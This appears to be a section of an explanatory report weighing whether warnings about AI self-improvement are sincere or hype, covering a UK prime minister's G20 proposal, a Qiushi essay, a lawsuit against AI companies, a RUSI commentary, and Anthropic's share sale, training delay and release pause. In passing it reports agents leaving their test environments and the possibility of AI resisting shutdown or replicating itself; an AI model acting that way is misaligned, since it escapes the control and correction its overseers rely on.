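The claim's influence is easier to see in politics, where people give reasons for their proposals. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI could be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. In a statement that the Prime Minister's Office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham was describing a possible future in which the lack of human direction would be the central concern, whereas some news outlets had wrongly described existing systems as improving without people.

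Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The agreement would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible could support nearly all of this, and the warning about self-improvement mainly makes the agreement more urgent.

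The same month, *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

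The *Qiushi* essay warns about agents leaving their test environments, which happened in 2026, and about an intelligence explosion, which is still a forecast, so the two warnings need different evidence. Public fear probably didn't prompt the essay, since Ipsos found people in Asia more excited than nervous about AI.

On 12 November, non-profits including Public Citizen, an American consumer group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to *Claims Journal*, the non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity. Those statements are broader than any claim about self-improvement, so the case doesn't depend on whether AI is writing its own code.

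Self-improvement is more central to some arguments for a ban. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons. It says of a nuclear weapon, "It cannot improve itself, replicate itself, or resist being shut down", and argues that superintelligent AI could do all three. These are three of the four abilities in FLI's poll question. Listing them together makes the warning powerful but hides how different they are. Companies can already test whether a model resists being shut down, but nobody has yet seen an AI improve itself for long without people.

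American politicians can call for restraint without mentioning self-improvement. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, who wants to "pump the brakes" until there are compulsory safeguards and a testing regime. Before the midterm elections, neither party had gained much from the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. Data centres had become a prominent issue in several major races.

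### Whether alarm is good for business

The suspicion that companies exaggerate the danger to promote themselves was strongest in November, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. On 10 November the company amended its filing to say that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Nine days later it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion. The Associated Press called the offering the biggest ever, and the company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day.

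Companies have a motive to warn that AI may soon build better AI, because investors can take the warning as a sign that the company has something enormously valuable. Companies have sometimes used grander words than their evidence supported, as OpenAI did with "instrumental in creating itself". But a warning in a filing is unlikely to be pure publicity, because US law makes companies liable for misleading statements in these documents. This gives them reason to disclose a danger they believe in and to avoid inventing one.

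The charge also needs evidence that alarm brings in money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, questions whether talk of extinction has caused hype and investment. It offers a simpler explanation. ChatGPT made people more interested in AI and more willing to invest in it, which sped up development and led to more concern about the risks. On this account, investment helped cause the fear rather than the reverse. The same could be true of coding agents, which companies pay for because they are useful.

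Alarm seems to be poor advertising to the general public. Americans have become more negative about AI, and 86% want companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. Company leaders' warnings now also appear in a lawsuit. Defenders of the charge can answer that investors matter more than the public for a share sale, and that large companies may welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Both answers are plausible, but they make the charge hard to test because almost any outcome would fit it.

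#### The delayed training run

Supporters of the companies can point to decisions that cost money. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

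The delay is weak evidence of sincerity because the company may lose little by it. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and the security improvements might have been worth making anyway. The AI Futures Project, which takes the danger seriously, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic with investors either. According to Fortune, the shares fell below the offer price within a week of the sale but stood about 45% above it on 4 December, four days after the announcement. Many things move a share price, so this doesn't show that investors liked the delay.

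A second measure is a better test of whether Anthropic is seeking publicity. The company has stopped releasing new frontier models for general use until its filters against misuse improve. It earns nothing from a model that customers can't use, and its competitors can keep releasing theirs, so publicity will become a less plausible explanation the longer the pause lasts.

#### Outside assessors and university scientists

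METR's unpaid assessment also counts against the idea that Anthropic invented the acceleration, although the redactions weaken it as evidence. Anthropic's August risk report counts against the idea too, because the public version made AI's effect on research sound smaller than the private version did. A company that only wanted to impress investors would have had little reason to publish the less striking statement.

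The warnings also come from people who don't sell AI. Hinton had left Google before his television interview, many of the researchers who wrote with Chan work at universities, and most of Field and colleagues' interviewees were worried about automated AI research. Few people in this debate are entirely disinterested, since academics have reputations and research grants to think about and campaign groups need donors. But these interests differ from a company's interest in a high share price, which can't explain why a retired scientist gives the same warning.
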